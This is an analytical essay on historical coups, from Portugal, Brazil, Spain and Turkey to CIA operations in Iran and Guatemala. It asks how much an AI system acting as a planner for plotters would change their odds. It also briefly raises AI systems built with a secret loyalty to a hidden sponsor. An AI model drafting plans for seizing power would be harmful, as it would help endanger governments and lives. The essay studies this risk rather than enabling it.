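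Rank mattered even among the rebels. Early that morning the army minister mistook Maia's column for loyal troops and asked it for protection. Maia, a captain, telephoned the command post and asked for a senior officer to come and arrest the minister. Otelo reminded him that this was a revolution, but ended up sending a lieutenant colonel. In the afternoon Caetano agreed to surrender to Spínola, so that power would not "fall into the street". Spínola, who had not led the coup, asked for the rebels' authorization before going to accept the surrender.

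### How many planners, and what else they brought

Very few people did the actual planning. Otelo wrote most of the Portuguese plan himself, and a staff of seven officers ran the operation from the command post while he coordinated, according to Lisbon's city council. In Turkey, a committee and Evren's immediate aides prepared the 1980 coup. The core of the Free Officers was also small.

These planners contributed more than plans. Evren had the authority to give orders, and the commanders' telephone numbers. Nasser had General Naguib's backing. Otelo belonged to the movement's elected leadership, had been through the March rising, and was on easy terms with the generals. Shortly before the coup, Spínola saw Otelo from his car at a red light in Lisbon and called him over to complain that Caetano wouldn't let him publish his book. Otelo told him to publish it and promised him the movement's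 support. The book came out a week later, was a great success, and contributed to the dismissal of the two generals.

If an AI system had drafted Otelo's 26 sheets in an afternoon, he would have saved most of three weeks. The time mattered because he feared that the secret police would soon get the movement's secrets out of the officers arrested in March. Evren had a general staff and no need to hurry, so he would have gained very little. Factions therefore have the most to gain from an AI planner, since they are short of both staff and time. They also fail about seven times in ten, and those that succeeded in Egypt and Portugal had first learned, through a club election or a vote at a meeting, that many fellow officers supported them.

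## Coups that had plans and failed

A coup can fail because its plan has an impossible timetable or leaves out something important. A sound plan can also fail because a key commander refuses to take part, the government finds out, or the plotters have bad luck. An AI planner could fix a bad timetable, but it could do much less about a commander who refuses. Plots in Brazil, Spain and Turkey left enough evidence to examine why each failed, though the causes overlap.

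### Brazil, 2022

President Jair Bolsonaro lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, after repeatedly alleging without evidence that the electronic voting system was prone to fraud. In the two months before Lula took office, officers and aides around Bolsonaro put a great deal of their planning in writing. MPF's *Sustentação oral*, a speech in which federal prosecutors asked the Supreme Court to convict one group of defendants, gives a detailed account. The speech presents only the prosecution's case, but it quotes the defendants' messages at length.

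Mário Fernandes, a retired general who worked in the presidency, wrote a document called "Green and Yellow Dagger" that outlined a plan to assassinate Lula, Vice President-elect Geraldo Alckmin and Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes. According to the prosecutors, Fernandes printed it at the presidential palace on 9 November and took it to Bolsonaro's residence, then printed three copies on 6 December. Lieutenant Colonel Hélio Ferreira Lima made a spreadsheet listing the stages of a takeover, including a disinformation campaign, a presidential decree, arrests and a crisis cabinet.

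Aides also drafted the decree. According to the police report summarized in *Brazil's Bolsonaro planned and participated in a 2022 coup plot* (Savarese and Hughes, 2024), it would have opened an investigation into the election and suspended the electoral court's powers.

The plotters knew they still needed the army's high command. On 12 November several of them met at the home of General Walter Braga Netto. Mauro Cid, Bolsonaro's aide-de-camp, later became a cooperating witness. In a court transcript published by Congresso em Foco (2026), he says the others all thought something had to happen to make the president willing to sign a document. Two days later, a major who had been at the meeting complained to Cid of "maximum enthusiasm" and "zero resources".

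On 28 November a group of special forces officers met in the party room of an apartment building in Brasília to discuss how to influence their superiors. They typed their conclusions into WhatsApp under standard military planning headings, including the desired end state and the "center of gravity", meaning the opponent's main source of strength. They named Justice Moraes as the center of gravity and a "lack of cohesion" within the army as the main obstacle. They responded with an open letter from serving officers to the army commander, General Freire Gomes. A sympathetic broadcaster publicized the letter and identified the generals who were holding out.

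On 7 December the defense minister summoned the commanders to the presidential residence, where Filipe Martins, one of Bolsonaro's advisers, presented a draft decree meant to give the takeover a legal basis, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *Ex-comandantes do Exército e da FAB confirmam à PF que Bolsonaro fez* (2024). A second meeting followed a week later at the defense ministry. Brasil de Fato's *Ex-comandantes de Exército e FAB confirmam golpismo de Bolsonaro* (2024) reports that the army and air force commanders told police that the navy commander had signaled support but that the two of them had rejected the proposals. Their accounts differ on whether Freire Gomes, the army commander, threatened to arrest the president. Bolsonaro never signed the decree, and witnesses told investigators that the plan did not go ahead because the two commanders refused.

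Prosecutors say that six soldiers were in the field on 15 December, carrying out the part of the plan aimed at Moraes, and stopped when they learned that the army command had not joined. A federal police officer on Lula's security team had been passing information to the plotters. In January, still angry about the failure, he told a friend in messages that all the troops had wanted a coup, "100%", and that "only the generals" had prevented it. He thought Bolsonaro should have gone ahead with the colonels.

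He may have been right about the troops he knew, but plotters mostly hear from people willing to talk to them. Going ahead with the colonels would also have turned a chain-of-command coup into a factional one, with a much lower chance of success.

The Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro and seven close allies in September 2025 and sentenced him to 27 years and three months. International IDEA's *Former President Jair Bolsonaro and allies are convicted for coup attempt* (2025) reports 29 convictions across all the trials. In November 2025 three soldiers and a police officer received between 21 and 24 years for planning to kill Lula (Tamsut, *Brazil sentences military officers over plot to kill Lula*, 2025). Brasil de Fato's *Coup plot* reports that in December the court convicted Fernandes, Martins and three others, and acquitted a sixth defendant for lack of evidence. Fernandes received 26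 years and six months, according to Particle News' *Moraes orders Army to state whether convicted general qualifies for conjugal visits*.

Some of these terms may become shorter. In May 2026 Congress changed how courts calculate sentences for attempted coups, and on 6 December a majority of the Supreme Court voted to uphold the change, according to The Straits Times' *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law that could reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's* (2026). Nobody yet knows how much the change will shorten the sentence of Bolsonaro, who is under house arrest.

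The defendants have described the documents as much more innocent than the court found them. Peoples Dispatch's *Brazilian general confesses he authored plan to kill Lula* (2025) reports that Fernandes admitted writing "Green and Yellow Dagger" but called it "a thought of mine that was digitized". He said he had printed it only because he disliked reading on a screen, had torn it up soon afterwards and had shown it to nobody. He blamed the three copies on the printer's settings. Ferreira Lima said the spreadsheet was part of his job, which included anticipating worrying scenarios such as electoral fraud. The special forces officers described their meeting as an informal gathering of friends, and argued that they couldn't have influenced a four-star general anyway. Moraes, one of the intended victims, was also one of the judges. Bolsonaro denies everything and calls the trial political.

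Ferreira Lima's defense is plausible in general, since staff officers do write up unpleasant scenarios as part of their job. But besides the documents, the prosecutors had messages, palace entry records and phone location data showing what the people who wrote them did next.

It's hard to find a failure in Brazil that a better planner could have prevented. The refusals stopped the assassination plan before it could be tested. The officers who met on 28 November had correctly identified the obstacles. They also lacked a pretext, because the armed forces' own inspectors had found no fraud. Cid had told one of the officers as much on 1 November: "No silver bullet." An AI system might have drafted a more persuasive letter. It might also have warned the plotters early on that Freire Gomes wouldn't change his mind, in which case its most useful advice would have been to abandon the coup.

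### Spain, 1981 and 1982

Spanish officers attempted a coup in February 1981 and plotted another for October 1982. The second plan was more precise, but it was never attempted.

On 23 February 1981 Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero of the Civil Guard, a militarized police force, stormed the lower house of Spain's parliament with armed men. Lieutenant General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. A third leader, General Alfonso Armada, entered the parliament building intending to set up a "government of national salvation". According to Ara's *What do the 23-F papers leave unresolved?* (2026), questions about that government remain open.

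Spain's 1981 coup collapsed after King Juan Carlos opposed it. *Spain releases secret 1981 coup documents after 45 years* (Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono, 2026) reports that the Spanish government released 153 documents on the coup in February 2026. One records the king ordering Milans del Bosch to stop, with the words "This must end once and for all", according to Catalan News' *Declassified documents reveal that 6 intelligence agents were involved in 1981 coup*.

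Spain in English's *Declassified documents in Spain lift shadow over former king Juan Carlos* (2026) reports that the plotters, in the released papers, also blamed the coup's failure on their having let the king go free and treated him "as if he were a gentleman". That sounds like a planning error, and a competent staff officer would surely have asked beforehand what the king might do.

But arresting the king might not have worked either. Officers who obeyed his order to stand down would not necessarily have followed men who had locked him up. The rebels in Tokyo in 1936 had a similar problem with their emperor. Defeated plotters also have a reason to blame their failure on not arresting the king, since this implies that they came close to winning and is more flattering than concluding that too few of their fellow officers wanted to join them.

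Some agents of Spain's intelligence service, CESID, knew in advance about the coup attempt of 23 February 1981 (23-F), and others helped with it or with covering it up afterwards, so secrecy was not the main problem. According to Ara's *The documents of 23-F shore up the official version of the coup*, one of the documents links an agent and a general to another coup, planned for June 1981, which never took place.

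In 1982, three Spanish officers, two colonels and a lieutenant colonel, planned to take power on 27 October, the day before a general election that the Socialists were likely to win. Their plan set times for its main stages and covered the rest of the country as well as Madrid. The government already had the three under surveillance when one of them, Colonel Luis Muñoz Gutiérrez, visited Milans del Bosch in prison. Investigators later found 504 pages of plans in Muñoz Gutiérrez's car. Ministers decided to act at once rather than keep watching, and police arrested all three on 2 October. The Socialists won the election easily. In 1984 a military court sentenced each of the three to twelve years and a day.

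A better planner could hardly have rescued this plot. Its plans already ran to 504 pages, far more than the 26 sheets Otelo needed in Portugal, and nothing in them could stop the surveillance. The prison visit also suggests that the colonels lacked authority. They planned to free Milans del Bosch to help lead the coup, presumably because a famous lieutenant general could command obedience that they could not. It is unknown whether the army would have followed even him a second time.

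### Turkey, 2016

Better planning could have made the most difference in Turkey. The coup attempt began on 15 July 2016 but had been planned for 3:00 the next morning, according to Gürsoy's *The 15 July 2016 Failed Coup and the Security Sector*. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States, who denied that his movement was involved. The government had been planning to purge officers linked to the movement at a promotions meeting in August, so any of them who took part had to act before then.

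According to the indictment, a major warned the national intelligence agency of the coup at 14:20 on 15 July. DW's *Questions abound, one year after Turkey's coup that wasn't* (2017) puts the tip-off at 14:45 and says it concerned a plot to kidnap the agency's chief. The agency alerted the general staff, which closed Turkish airspace to military flights and ordered soldiers to stay in their barracks. These orders did not stop the coup, but the plotters realized from them that somebody knew. Fearing arrest, they started at about 22:00. Security sources quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Intelligence failure in the coup attempt?* said this was six hours ahead of schedule, though by Gürsoy's times it was about five.

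Starting early caused the plotters a great deal of trouble. Al-Monitor's *How they blew the coup* (2016) describes loosely connected groups acting without coordination, some of which had no way to learn that the time had changed. The commandos sent to seize President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan at a seaside resort had handed in their phones, so they kept to the original schedule, arrived at around 3:00 and found him gone. Because the coup began early, millions of people were also still out in Istanbul and Ankara when Erdoğan went on television and called on citizens to take to the streets. Most of them would have been asleep at 3:00 in the morning.

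Preparing for a forced early start is ordinary contingency work, and the plotters evidently hadn't done enough of it. Software that can rework a schedule in seconds might have helped them revise the plan, but they also had to get the new plan to everyone involved, and it would have been no use to commandos without phones. A planner couldn't have stopped the major from going to the intelligence agency either, although a cautious one might have recommended calling off the coup once he had. According to Al-Monitor, the plotters chose to go ahead instead.

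It's also unclear how much the early start mattered compared with the opposition inside the armed forces. *Turkey's Failed Coup*, an analysis written soon afterwards, lists the timing as the second reason for the failure and says that the rush left many strategic institutions uncaptured. Gürsoy agrees that the rush badly weakened the plotters, but ultimately attributes the failure to officers who opposed the coup. The plotters had captured the chief of the general staff, but the commander of the First Army went on television to announce that the coup was illegal and would fail. His statement and those of Erdoğan, the prime minister and the opposition leaders discouraged other officers from joining. Loyal units fought the plotters on the ground and in the air, and most of the police stayed with the government. By the time the coup ended, about 13 hours after it began, 249 civilians and people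 on the government's side had died.

Early in the night, a junior officer killed Brigadier General Semih Terzi, one of the leading plotters, which demoralized the others and disrupted their chain of command. Plotters who send troops against an army they haven't won over risk losses of this kind, though no planner could have predicted that particular death.

Much about the plan remains unknown. The plotters called themselves the Peace at Home Council, and a year later DW reported that hardly anything was known about the council's 38 members or whom they meant to put in charge of the country. Turkey's main opposition party suggested that the government knew about the attempt in advance and let it happen. If so, the tip-off and the early start would need a different explanation. Gürsoy treats this as an unproven alternative, but considers it clear that officers opposed to the coup defeated it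 either way.

### Why the causes of failure are hard to count

Four cases can show that refusal and discovery sometimes defeat a well-developed plan, but not how often. Powell and Thyne's dataset records whether each coup failed, but not why. A data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) describes each failed attempt in that dataset, in more than a hundred pages. A researcher could use such case notes to count causes, but would have to decide how to classify coups that failed for several reasons. In Turkey, the informer, the rushed start, the broken communications and the loyal commanders all contributed, and a count that allowed one cause per coup would leave out three of them.

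The manuals' standard advice is that capturing the leader is a key objective. The failures in Spain and Turkey appear to support this, since both the king and Erdoğan stayed free to speak. But Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, notes that researchers had not checked the claim against data. Such a check is also hard to interpret, because a leader whose guards have already changed sides is easy to capture, so a capture may be a sign that the coup was already succeeding.

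Comparing similar attempts in one country avoids some of these problems. Esen points out that small factions with little support from the high command staged the Turkish coup attempts of 1960, 1962 and 1963. The first overthrew a government with strong popular support, while a weaker government put down the other two. Esen concludes that neither the balance of forces nor public support explains the difference, and favors Singh's coordination theory. In 1960 many officers joined only after they realized the coup was succeeding. The 1960 plotters had also placed allies in important posts, which may have helped and which a better operations order can't replace.

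The evidence is also biased whichever cases are chosen, because investigators find plans mostly in the homes, phones and cars of people who lost. Historians know a great deal about the German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in 1944, and prosecutors about South Korea's declaration of martial law in 2024, because both attempts failed and were investigated. Successful plotters control the archives and seldom have to explain their plans in court. Otelo's plan is an exception, because Portugal came to celebrate his coup. So the many detailed plans among known failures don't show that detailed plans are useless. Successful coups may have had better plans that nobody seized. Abandoned plots may have had plans too, and those are even less likely to turn up.

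A document that looks like a coup plan does not always come from a real plot. In 2010 Turkish prosecutors accused more than 300 officers of involvement in a plan called Sledgehammer, and a court convicted many of them. According to Gürsoy, it later emerged that prosecutors and police officers with alleged links to the Gülen movement had run the investigation. The government supported the case while it was allied with the movement, then turned against the case after the two fell out. In April 2015, after a retrial, a court acquitted all the defendants. By then the original trials had made it possible for some of the officers whom the government would later accuse of the 2016 coup attempt to be promoted.

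## Foreign intelligence services as planners of coups

Unlike the plotters in Portugal, Brazil and Spain, those in a few other coups had a foreign intelligence service do much of their planning. This is the closest historical precedent for getting a plan from an AI system. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) planned operations that ended with the fall of governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. Its historians later wrote classified accounts of both, parts of which the agency has released.

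The CIA has three internal histories of the Iranian coup. Donald Wilber, one of the chief planners, wrote the first in 1954. It became public only when someone leaked it to The New York Times, according to the National Security Archive (2000), a research institute. Corrigan wrote the second, *The Battle for Iran*, about two decades later, and Koch (1998) wrote the third, *Zendebad, Shah!* CIA staff destroyed most of the operation's files in 1962 to free filing space, so both later historians relied on Wilber's history and on interviews with participants.

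### Iran, 1953

Iran nationalized the British-owned oil company in 1951, under a bill that Mohammad Mossadeq put to parliament shortly before becoming prime minister. Britain responded with an embargo and looked for a way to remove Mossadeq, but its foreign secretary thought no covert operation would succeed without American support. The United States gave that support after Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953. American officials cared less about the oil than the British did, and more about the risk of a communist takeover.

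The CIA did much more than plan the coup. In April its director approved $1 million for the Tehran station to spend in any way that would bring Mossadeq down, according to the text of Wilber's history on Iran Online. The Durango Herald reports that the operation also used propaganda and bribed members of parliament. The State Department worked out how to privately assure the Shah (Iran's monarch) and a new prime minister of American help while publicly denying any wish to interfere. The Americans chose General Fazlollah Zahedi as the new prime minister. He was the only opposition figure who had consistently opposed Mossadeq and had a sizeable following.

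The planners knew that the coup depended on the army. American military attachés reported that nearly all Iranian officers were loyal to the Shah, but that Mossadeq controlled the army through its chief of staff. They thought more than 99% of officers would probably obey the Shah if he gave the order. *U.S. Ambassador Loy Henderson and Some CIA Officials Initially Disagreed* (Byrne, 2014) reports that Henderson had warned early on that the army would not take the lead without the Shah's active cooperation. The Americans therefore wanted the Shah to sign royal decrees dismissing Mossadeq and appointing Zahedi. An Iranian ally went to the French Riviera to persuade the Shah's twin sister to lobby him. She flew to Tehran but failed to persuade him, and he did not sign until mid-August.

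The coup began just before midnight on 15 August and had collapsed by morning. Colonel Nassiri, who commanded the Imperial Guard, went to arrest Mossadeq, but loyal troops arrested him instead. A general who was supposed to take over the army's headquarters saw soldiers around the building and turned back. The Shah flew to Baghdad. In Washington, CIA headquarters and the State Department were ready to give up. They had no contingency plan for losing the army's support. Koch suggests that the CIA's analysts might have helped to write one if the planners had not excluded them to keep the plot secret.

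Kermit Roosevelt, the CIA officer running the operation from Tehran, stayed and changed tactics. He still had the decrees, and he began publicizing the idea that Mossadeq was now the one holding power illegally. On the morning of 19 August, well-known athletes led a crowd in support of the Shah. Clerics had been telling the poor of south Tehran that the communists were taking over. Koch writes that the CIA helped start the demonstrations but that they then grew on their own, to a size that surprised even Roosevelt. Crowds also came out in distant cities where he had neither the money nor the agents to organize them.

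The army usually waited to see who controlled the streets. By late morning, truckloads of soldiers were joining the crowds, and that afternoon the Shah's supporters were broadcasting from Radio Tehran. Mossadeq escaped over his garden wall. Much as Singh's coordination theory would predict, the soldiers changed sides that morning because of the crowds they saw, not because of any document in Washington. Koch similarly says that civilians were willing to demonstrate for the Shah only once they saw others doing it.

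### Whose coup was it?

Historians disagree about how much the CIA mattered in Iran. According to Koch, books from before the 1979 revolution tend to give it the central role, while later writers such as Sepehr Zabih put more weight on Iranian politics. The political scientist Amos Perlmutter thought Mossadeq would have fallen anyway and that the CIA's part was "not very significant". Darioush Bayandor, a former Iranian diplomat, argues that the American operation failed halfway through and that Iranian officers completed the overthrow while Roosevelt stood by. The Washington Times (2010) found only "a very thin element of truth" in his account.

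Koch replies that Mossadeq's opponents were too divided and timid to act without outside help, and points to how quickly they went into hiding after Nassiri's arrest. That is decent evidence that they needed Roosevelt, but much weaker evidence that they needed the CIA's plan, because the attempt that collapsed that night was the CIA's plan. Koch praises Roosevelt's leadership and his ability to "put some backbone into the key players", along with Wilber's idea of presenting Iranians with a choice between the Shah and communism. That idea was part of the planning and seems to have worked, but the military part of the plan failed.

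The surviving evidence may never settle the matter. MERIP's *The CIA Looks Back at the 1953 Coup in Iran* (2000) cites an eyewitness who said that the Americans spent so much on crowds that the dollar fell from 128 rials to less than 80. If so, the demonstrations were less spontaneous than the CIA's historian believed. Most of the people who would know are dead, and nearly everyone who has written about the coup had some reason to credit or blame one side.

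The CIA's role in Colonel Husni al-Za'im's seizure of power in Syria in March 1949 may also have been overstated. Miles Copeland, then the CIA's station chief in Damascus, wrote twenty years later that an American attaché had suggested the coup to Za'im and guided him through the preparations. A British attaché reported that Za'im had been thinking about a coup since 1947, well before he met the American. In a later memoir, Copeland conceded that it had been "Husni's show all the way". Foreign planners can overstate their own importance, and people selling AI planning tools may be tempted to do the same.

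### Guatemala, 1954

CIA officials had been working since 1952 on ways to remove Guatemala's president, Jacobo Árbenz, whose land reform threatened the American-owned United Fruit Company and who allowed the communist party to operate openly. Roosevelt's superiors went ahead in Guatemala despite his warning against drawing the wrong lesson from Iran. "Now we'll think we can walk on water, everywhere," he had told an audience that included Eisenhower.

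American support was more visible this time. According to History Cooperative, the Eisenhower administration had pressured other countries in the Americas earlier in 1954 into adopting a resolution implying that Guatemala had become a communist beachhead. On 17 June, Colonel Carlos Castillo Armas crossed into Guatemala from Honduras with several hundred men. The CIA gave him logistical support, jammed Guatemalan radio, broadcast false reports of a large rebel advance, and sent planes over the capital.

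The historian Douglas Kraft, quoted in The Foreign Service Journal (2004), writes that the invading rebels met fierce opposition and stalled. But the Guatemalan army then refused to fight, and Árbenz resigned on 27 June. ADST, an American organization that collects diplomats' recollections, attributes this to propaganda that convinced Guatemalans that a major invasion was under way. Kraft writes that senior officers also feared the United States might invade if the rebels failed.

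The comparison with AI depends partly on which of these fears mattered more, because an AI system could write false radio bulletins but couldn't make anyone afraid of the United States Army. Nicholas Cullather wrote the CIA's declassified history of the operation. In a passage reproduced by the College of Wooster, he describes the claim that air attacks and radio broadcasts made Árbenz lose his nerve as an agency "legend" promoted by officials close to the operation. According to Siegel, writing for the National Security Archive, Cullather concluded that the CIA owed its success largely to luck and good timing.

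Even then, Castillo Armas, whom the CIA had backed, came to power only after negotiations. The index to the State Department's volume of documents on Guatemala lists two successive juntas of Guatemalan officers and a meeting in El Salvador.

According to Koch, the two successes persuaded CIA officials that they could change governments cheaply and almost at will. They tried to do the same in Cuba in 1961, but the landing at the Bay of Pigs was a disaster.

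### How often American operations worked

The operations in Iran and Guatemala are famous partly because they succeeded. Lindsey O'Rourke, a political scientist at Boston College, searched the archives for every American attempt to replace a foreign government between 1947 and 1989. O'Rourke counted a covert operation only if at least three government documents showed that it had happened. The search found 64 covert operations, of which 25 (39%) brought the American-backed side to power. *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of the resulting book, notes that there were also six overt operations, such as the invasions of Grenada and Panama, and that these succeeded 66% of the time.

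These figures are not a success rate for coups. On the podcast Book Club with Jeffrey Sachs, O'Rourke broke them down by method:

| Method | Operations | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting armed dissidents | 35 | 4 |
| Interfering in elections | 16 | 12 |
| Assassination | 3 | 0 |

The other two methods were sponsoring coups and encouraging popular revolutions. By subtraction, at least nine of the 25 successes must have come from these two, which suggests they worked much better than arming rebels. A success rate for coups alone is harder to work out, because O'Rourke counts each campaign as one case even if it used several methods. For example, eight years of American efforts against Cuba, including the Bay of Pigs, an assassination program and several coup attempts, count as one failure.

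Success seems to have depended heavily on the target. The success rate was about 10% against allies of the Soviet Union, 43% against non-aligned states and 70% against America's own allies. Operations did best where the side Washington favored was already close to winning, and in some of the elections that side led the polls before any American help arrived. The methods also differed between these groups of countries, so the comparison is imperfect, but it would be hard to explain so large a gap by differences in the quality of American planning.

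Presidents kept approving covert operations despite receiving several official studies that found such operations seldom worked. Grauer notes that between 1949 and 1961 the United States began 18 covert operations against communist governments, all of which supported dissident groups and failed. O'Rourke argues that officials kept trying covert action because they thought they had little to lose.

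### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI system and a foreign service can both provide expertise that the plotters lack, without taking up the time of officers who have regular jobs to do. This matters most for factions. (Foreign armies have also trained officers who went on to lead coups, but those officers still had to do their own planning.)

The CIA and an AI planner otherwise have much less in common. The CIA could pay people, while an AI system has no money of its own. It has no army either, so it can't give officers the reason to surrender that the Guatemalans had. It also can't promise a new government loans, weapons or diplomatic recognition. These three differences make an AI planner less dangerous than a foreign sponsor, because it lacks much of what may have decided the outcome in 1953 and 1954.

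An AI planner would also be weak on contacts. The CIA reached the Shah through his sister, and it had Iranian allies who knew which athletes could draw a crowd. Many of its Iran specialists had spent years in the Middle East. One of them, John Waller, told Koch that there was no point in consulting "a man who's only read the books you've read". An AI system is trained on far more books than any analyst has read, which could make it more useful than the person Waller described. But its information about a particular general's loyalties would still be limited to what someone had written down or told it.

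An AI system would also learn of the day's events secondhand, from whatever reports the plotters sent. Roosevelt's superiors were in much the same position in August 1953. From Washington, they wanted to stop the operation, but Roosevelt could see the streets for himself and carried on. He later joked that he had deliberately not told them what was happening. With good communications, an AI system could receive reports constantly and revise its advice in minutes, so this disadvantage would be smaller than it was for them.

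Foreign sponsors have their own interests, which makes AI look more dangerous by comparison. The CIA's aims in Iran included a government that would reach an oil settlement, according to an internal history quoted by Common Dreams (2013). Zahedi had to be acceptable to London and Washington as well as to Iranian officers. A foreign service can also abandon a plot when its government's priorities change, or even expose the plotters. An AI system has no foreign policy interests of its own and wouldn't abandon its user to improve relations with the government. But someone could build a system with the kind of secret loyalty that Forethought describes, and plotters who relied on it would then have a foreign or corporate sponsor without knowing it.

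Using a foreign service can expose a plot in other ways. In 1957 the CIA paid Syrian officers to join a coup, and some of them went to Syrian intelligence, turned in the money and named the Americans who had paid them. O'Rourke found that in 70% of cases someone accused the United States at the time. Officers who dislike their government may well dislike foreign interference more, and plotters who got their plan from an AI system would not have to explain why they were working for Washington. They would still have to approach the same officers, though, any of whom could report them.

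The largest difference between a foreign intelligence service and an AI system may be who can get its help. Most people who would like to overthrow a government have never had the CIA's support. The agency had to want the same outcome, find a plausible replacement and get approval from the White House. Domestic politics can also restrain it. Nedal and Schramm (2025) argue in *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress* that attention from Congress limits covert action. An AI system willing to help could assist any number of plots at once, including many that a foreign service would turn down as hopeless.

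O'Rourke's point about cheapness may not mean that such plots would multiply, even though an AI plan would cost far less than a covert operation. Covert action appealed to American presidents partly because other people took the risks. When an operation failed, the target government usually punished the local participants, while American officials kept their jobs. Officers who get a plan from an AI system still have to carry it out themselves, and they would face prison or death if it failed. A free plan may therefore tempt them less than cheap operations tempted American presidents.

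## Whether a shortage of planning skill limits coups

A plan from an AI system makes a coup more likely only if the lack of a plan helped hold the plotters back. Economists call the shortage that limits an outcome the binding constraint, and easing any other shortage changes little. A bakery that has run out of flour can't bake more bread with a second oven. Similarly, if plotters have mostly lacked soldiers who would obey them, an AI planner would help them little.

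### A simple model

Suppose a coup succeeds only if four things go right. The plot stays secret until it begins, the units involved obey their orders, the plan is sound, and the waverers join. (Waverers are officers who wait to see which side is winning.) The chance of success, S, is then

S = secrecy × obedience × sound plan × waverers joining

where each factor is a probability between 0 and 1.

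In an invented example, some colonels have a 0.6 chance of keeping their secret, a 0.5 chance that their troops will obey, a 0.7 chance that their plan is sound and a 0.7 chance that the waverers will join. Multiplying these gives S, their chance of success, as about 0.15. If an AI planner raises the chance of a sound plan to 0.95, S rises by roughly a third to about 0.20, but the coup would still fail about four times out of five.

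No factor can rise above 1, so improving a factor of value p can multiply S by at most 1/p. The colonels' plan has a 0.7 chance of being sound, so a flawless plan would multiply S by about 1.43, bringing it to only 0.21. Perfect obedience would double S to 0.29. The model strictly has no binding constraint, because raising any factor by 10% raises S by 10%, but the factors differ in how much they can still rise. If the plotters' own plan had only a 0.2 chance of being sound, a very good planner could multiply S almost fivefold.

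The model's main weakness is that its factors aren't independent. A plan that puts troops in many places at once may convince waverers that the coup is winning. If the colonels' better plan also raised the last factor from 0.7 to 0.85, S would be 0.24 instead of 0.20. But Quinlivan, who wrote about coup-proofing, argued that technically skilled officers depend on detailed plans and close coordination, which give the security services more to discover. If the extra detail cut the chance of secrecy from 0.6 to 0.45, S would fall from 0.20 to about 0.15, where it was before the better plan.

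Nobody has measured any of these factors for a real coup, but researchers have measured whether countries have more coups when their officers get more training.

### Officers who trained in the United States

Savage and Caverley (2017), in *When human capital threatens the Capitol*, studied 189 countries from 1970 to 2009, focusing on International Military Education and Training (IMET), an American program that pays for foreign officers to take courses lasting from a few weeks to a year. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of an event, and allowed for wealth, economic growth, type of government, military spending, civil war and the time since the last coup, among other things. As a check, they also matched cases that had received training with similar ones that hadn't.

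The predicted chance of a military-backed coup attempt was roughly twice as high in a country at the 75th percentile for officers trained as in one at the 25th. The absolute increase is small. In *Europe is training military forces in weak states*, Savage estimates that the chance rises from 1% to 2% a year in the average case.

According to The Nation's *The Pentagon Has a Small Coup Problem*, there were 165 coup attempts in 3,274 country-years with American training (a country-year is one country observed for one year) and 110 in 4,101 country-years without it, or 5.0% against 2.7%. Of the 165 attempts, 72 (44%) succeeded. The Journalist's Resource reports that about two thirds of all the successes were in the group with training, which implies that roughly 35 of the other 110 attempts (32%) succeeded. Soldiers in countries with training therefore tried about 1.9 times as often, and their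 attempts succeeded about 1.4 times as often. These raw counts are not adjusted for other differences between the countries, but most of the gap in successful coups comes from how often soldiers tried.

Coups are unlikely to have caused the training. American law requires the government to cut off IMET when soldiers overthrow an elected government, so countries with recent coups tend to get less of it. A larger problem is that the data record which countries received training but not whether the plotters themselves had received it.

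Savage and Caverley found no similar effect for other military aid. They argue this is because a ruler who is given money or equipment can shift other funds into coup-proofing, while skill belongs to the officers who acquire it. Saddam Hussein apparently saw the difference, since during the war with Iran he accepted many advanced weapons but refused to send soldiers abroad to learn to use them. If the ruler can also consult an AI planner, then by this argument it is less dangerous than a training course.

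In *U.S.-Trained Officers are Really Good at Overthrowing Governments (But It's a Coincidence)*, however, Seymour and McLauchlin found no relationship between training and coups across American training programs as a whole. They also point out that in Chad, foreign training of the regime's elite forces may have helped protect the regime. A later survey of the research, *Foreign Military Training and Coups d'État*, describes the results as mixed.

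### Military academies

In *Pitfalls of Professionalism?*, Böhmelt, Escribà-Folch and Pilster (2019) used logistic regression on data from 1950 to 2004 to test whether countries with a military academy have more coups. The yearly risk of a coup attempt was 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points higher in countries with an academy, depending on what else the model included. This is a large difference, since attempts occurred in only 4.8% of country-years.

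The link between academies and coups mostly gets stronger when the comparison uses the academies that existed up to 19 years before a coup. This fits officers' career paths, since a graduate usually needs at least 15 years to reach battalion command.

Böhmelt and colleagues conclude that academies raise the risk of a coup mainly outside democracies, but the evidence for that difference is thin. Their estimate of how much an academy multiplies the odds of a coup is higher for democracies than for other countries, but it rests on only 32 attempts and is too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. It is safer to say that nobody knows whether academies raise the risk in democracies, where coups are rare anyway.

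### What officers learn besides planning

Both results are weak evidence that skilled planners cause coups, because academies teach cadets who have only just joined the army, and officers learn staff work later. Böhmelt and colleagues explain the link through shared beliefs and trust between classmates, and they can't say which matters more. The core group behind Thailand's 1981 coup attempt came from a single academy class, and members of another class led the Thai coup of 1991. A Lebanese officer told a researcher, "Officers who graduate the same year cannot shoot at each other." In the model, friendships like these improve secrecy and make waverers more likely to join, and they could do so even if the academy taught no planning.

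Foreign courses also bring more than skill, as several of Savage and Caverley's own cases show:

- The junior officers who seized power in Guinea in 2008 had trained in Germany and could talk to one another in German.
- Captain Amadou Sanogo, who led Mali's 2012 coup, had studied English, intelligence and infantry tactics in the United States. He became popular with ordinary soldiers as an English instructor, and wore a US Marine Corps pin that marked him out as someone with powerful connections.
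- After the failed Thai coup of 1981, the 52 plotters, whose leaders had trained in America, spent five weeks in custody, went through a ceremony of apology and rejoined the army. Savage and Caverley think governments are reluctant to lose officers who are so hard to replace.

Lenient punishment makes a coup attempt more attractive but no more likely to work. An AI system can't provide classmates, a Marine Corps pin or a government's reluctance to punish, but it might give plotters confidence, as training also does.

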